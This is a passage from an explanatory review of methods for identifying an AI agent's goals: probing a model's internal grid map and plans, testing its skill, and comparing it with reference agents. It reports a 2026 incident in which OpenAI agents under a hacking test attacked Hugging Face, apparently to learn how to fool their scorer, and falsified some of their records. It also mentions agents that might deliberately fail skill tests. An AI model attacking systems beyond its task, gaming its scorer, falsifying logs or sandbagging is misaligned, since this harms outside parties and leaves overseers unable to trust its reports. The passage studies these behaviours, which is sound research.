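A language model may make a bad move because it has misread the grid. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that predicted from the model's activations what was in each square, such as a wall or the goal. It was right for roughly 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler linear probe was right for 39.1% on those grids. The first probe placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

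They then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. The table's last column gives the share of the model's mistakes on the true grid that were best moves on the decoded map.

| Side of grid | Best move on true grid | Best move on decoded map | Mistakes explained by decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
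| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The decoded map explains 57.9% of mistakes on average. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse calculation weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were mistakes on the decoded map, 86.6% were best moves on the true grid at size 7, and 61.1% at size 15. If the model acted on the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but it predicts them slightly worse. Some matches must also be due to chance. In mazes with no loops, where only one move is best, the decoded map explained 37.4% of mistakes, and a map that pointed in a random direction would explain about a quarter.

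Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map does worse because they reduced the probe's blurred picture to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed up to ten likely positions for each, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the true grid did. But more positions also make more moves count as best, so the fit would have improved even if the extra positions were wrong. A fair comparison would apply the same blur to maps unrelated to the model.

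The researchers also decoded the model's plans. Just before the model gave its answer, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model began to reason, the probe was right 41.5% of the time, but longer plans were easier to decode at that point. The probe got the next five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

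The evidence is weaker that the model uses this information in the form the probes found. In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from one run into another in which the model or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, though copying all the layers at once could change it.

### When lack of skill looks like lack of a goal

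An agent that pursues a goal badly can behave the same way as an agent that doesn't have the goal. Arghal and colleagues encountered this problem when they hid each part of the grid until the model came near it. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. In a likelihood calculation, "reach the goal square" might well have scored poorly as an explanation of these runs, although the models had been told to do that. The researchers left hidden grids out of the main study for this reason.

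The remedy is to test the agent's skill at the candidate goal itself, in a setting where the agent has a clear reason to pursue that goal. The experiments with keys happen to include such a test. The model fetched a key every time a door required one, yet it left the useless key behind in 83% of runs. Lack of skill can't explain that, so "collect keys" is a poor candidate for its main goal, even though keys had some influence on its behaviour. If the model had also failed to fetch keys when it needed them, the 83% figure would have been very weak evidence against that goal.

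The result of a skill test can be used directly in the likelihood. Suppose an agent fails to collect the coin in all ten levels it is given. If a skill test shows that it can reach coins in such levels 95% of the time, the chance of ten failures under the coin goal is about one in ten trillion. If it can reach them only 30% of the time, the chance is about 3%, and the coin could still be its goal.

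Skill tests are easier with language models, because an investigator can ask the model to pursue the candidate goal. An agent like the one in CoinRun takes no instructions. The investigator could give a copy a little extra training on the candidate goal, as in Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, but the copy may learn to do things the original could not. A skill test can also mislead if the agent has a reason to fail it, a possibility Arghal and colleagues mention for systems whose goals differ from those their designers intended.

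### Two candidate goals in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, considers why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files they had sent one another.

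Each agent's task was to obtain a piece of data, called a flag, by a specified method. Many of the tasks could not be completed that way. Two candidate goals for the attack were to obtain the answers and to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it.

The timing of the attack counts against the hypothesis that the agents wanted only the flags. About two days earlier, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. This is like removing the monsters from Monster Gridworld, because an agent that wanted only the flags had no further use for the attack. METR also considered whether the agents were looking for legitimate solutions, but many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had none.

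The agents' messages and reasoning support the other candidate goal. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped that records of other test runs would show how this check worked. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents presumably wanted this understanding to help them get a passing score, not for its own sake.

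METR understands that OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. A calculation based on the real scorer would have predicted that an agent trying to pass would submit its flag, so the goal "get a passing score" would have fitted the agents' behaviour badly. METR knew from the records of the agents' reasoning that they mistakenly believed the scorer made the check, and their behaviour makes sense only given that belief.

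Those records have weaknesses as evidence. At least 7% of them contained entries the agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests. The records were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous". METR also could not run the main model, so it could not put that model in a new situation where the two goals would lead to different actions.

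### Tests on agents with known goals

Simplifying the environment to a map is the best-supported approach. Langosco and colleagues used it to classify scripted agents correctly in a gridworld. Arghal and colleagues found that the best moves for the assigned goal matched most of GPT-OSS-20B's moves, but they already knew the goal and didn't try to pick it out from a list of rivals. Neither study shows that a map would work for a game like CoinRun, where it would leave out much more.

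The evidence partly supports classifiers and outcome scores. Xu and Rivera's classifiers recognised agents trained like their examples but failed when the researchers scrambled the policies. The coin score was higher for an agent trained to pursue the coin than for the standard agent, as it should be, but Armstrong and colleagues compared only a few agents.

Langosco and colleagues, Xu and Rivera, and Arghal and colleagues did not test whether an agent's known goal can be identified by comparing its actions with those of reference agents, or by estimating values from sampled episodes. METR's reading of agents' reasoning and messages was not tested this way either, because nobody knew the agents' goals independently.

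Testing the approximate methods directly would take fairly few resources in a game like CoinRun. One team could train ten agents to reach the coin and ten to move right, using levels that distinguish the two goals, and confirm that each agent had learned its goal. A second team would receive only recordings of the agents and use one of the methods to assign each agent a goal. The second team should also receive recordings of some half-trained agents, to find out how often the method assigns a different goal to an agent that only lacks skill.
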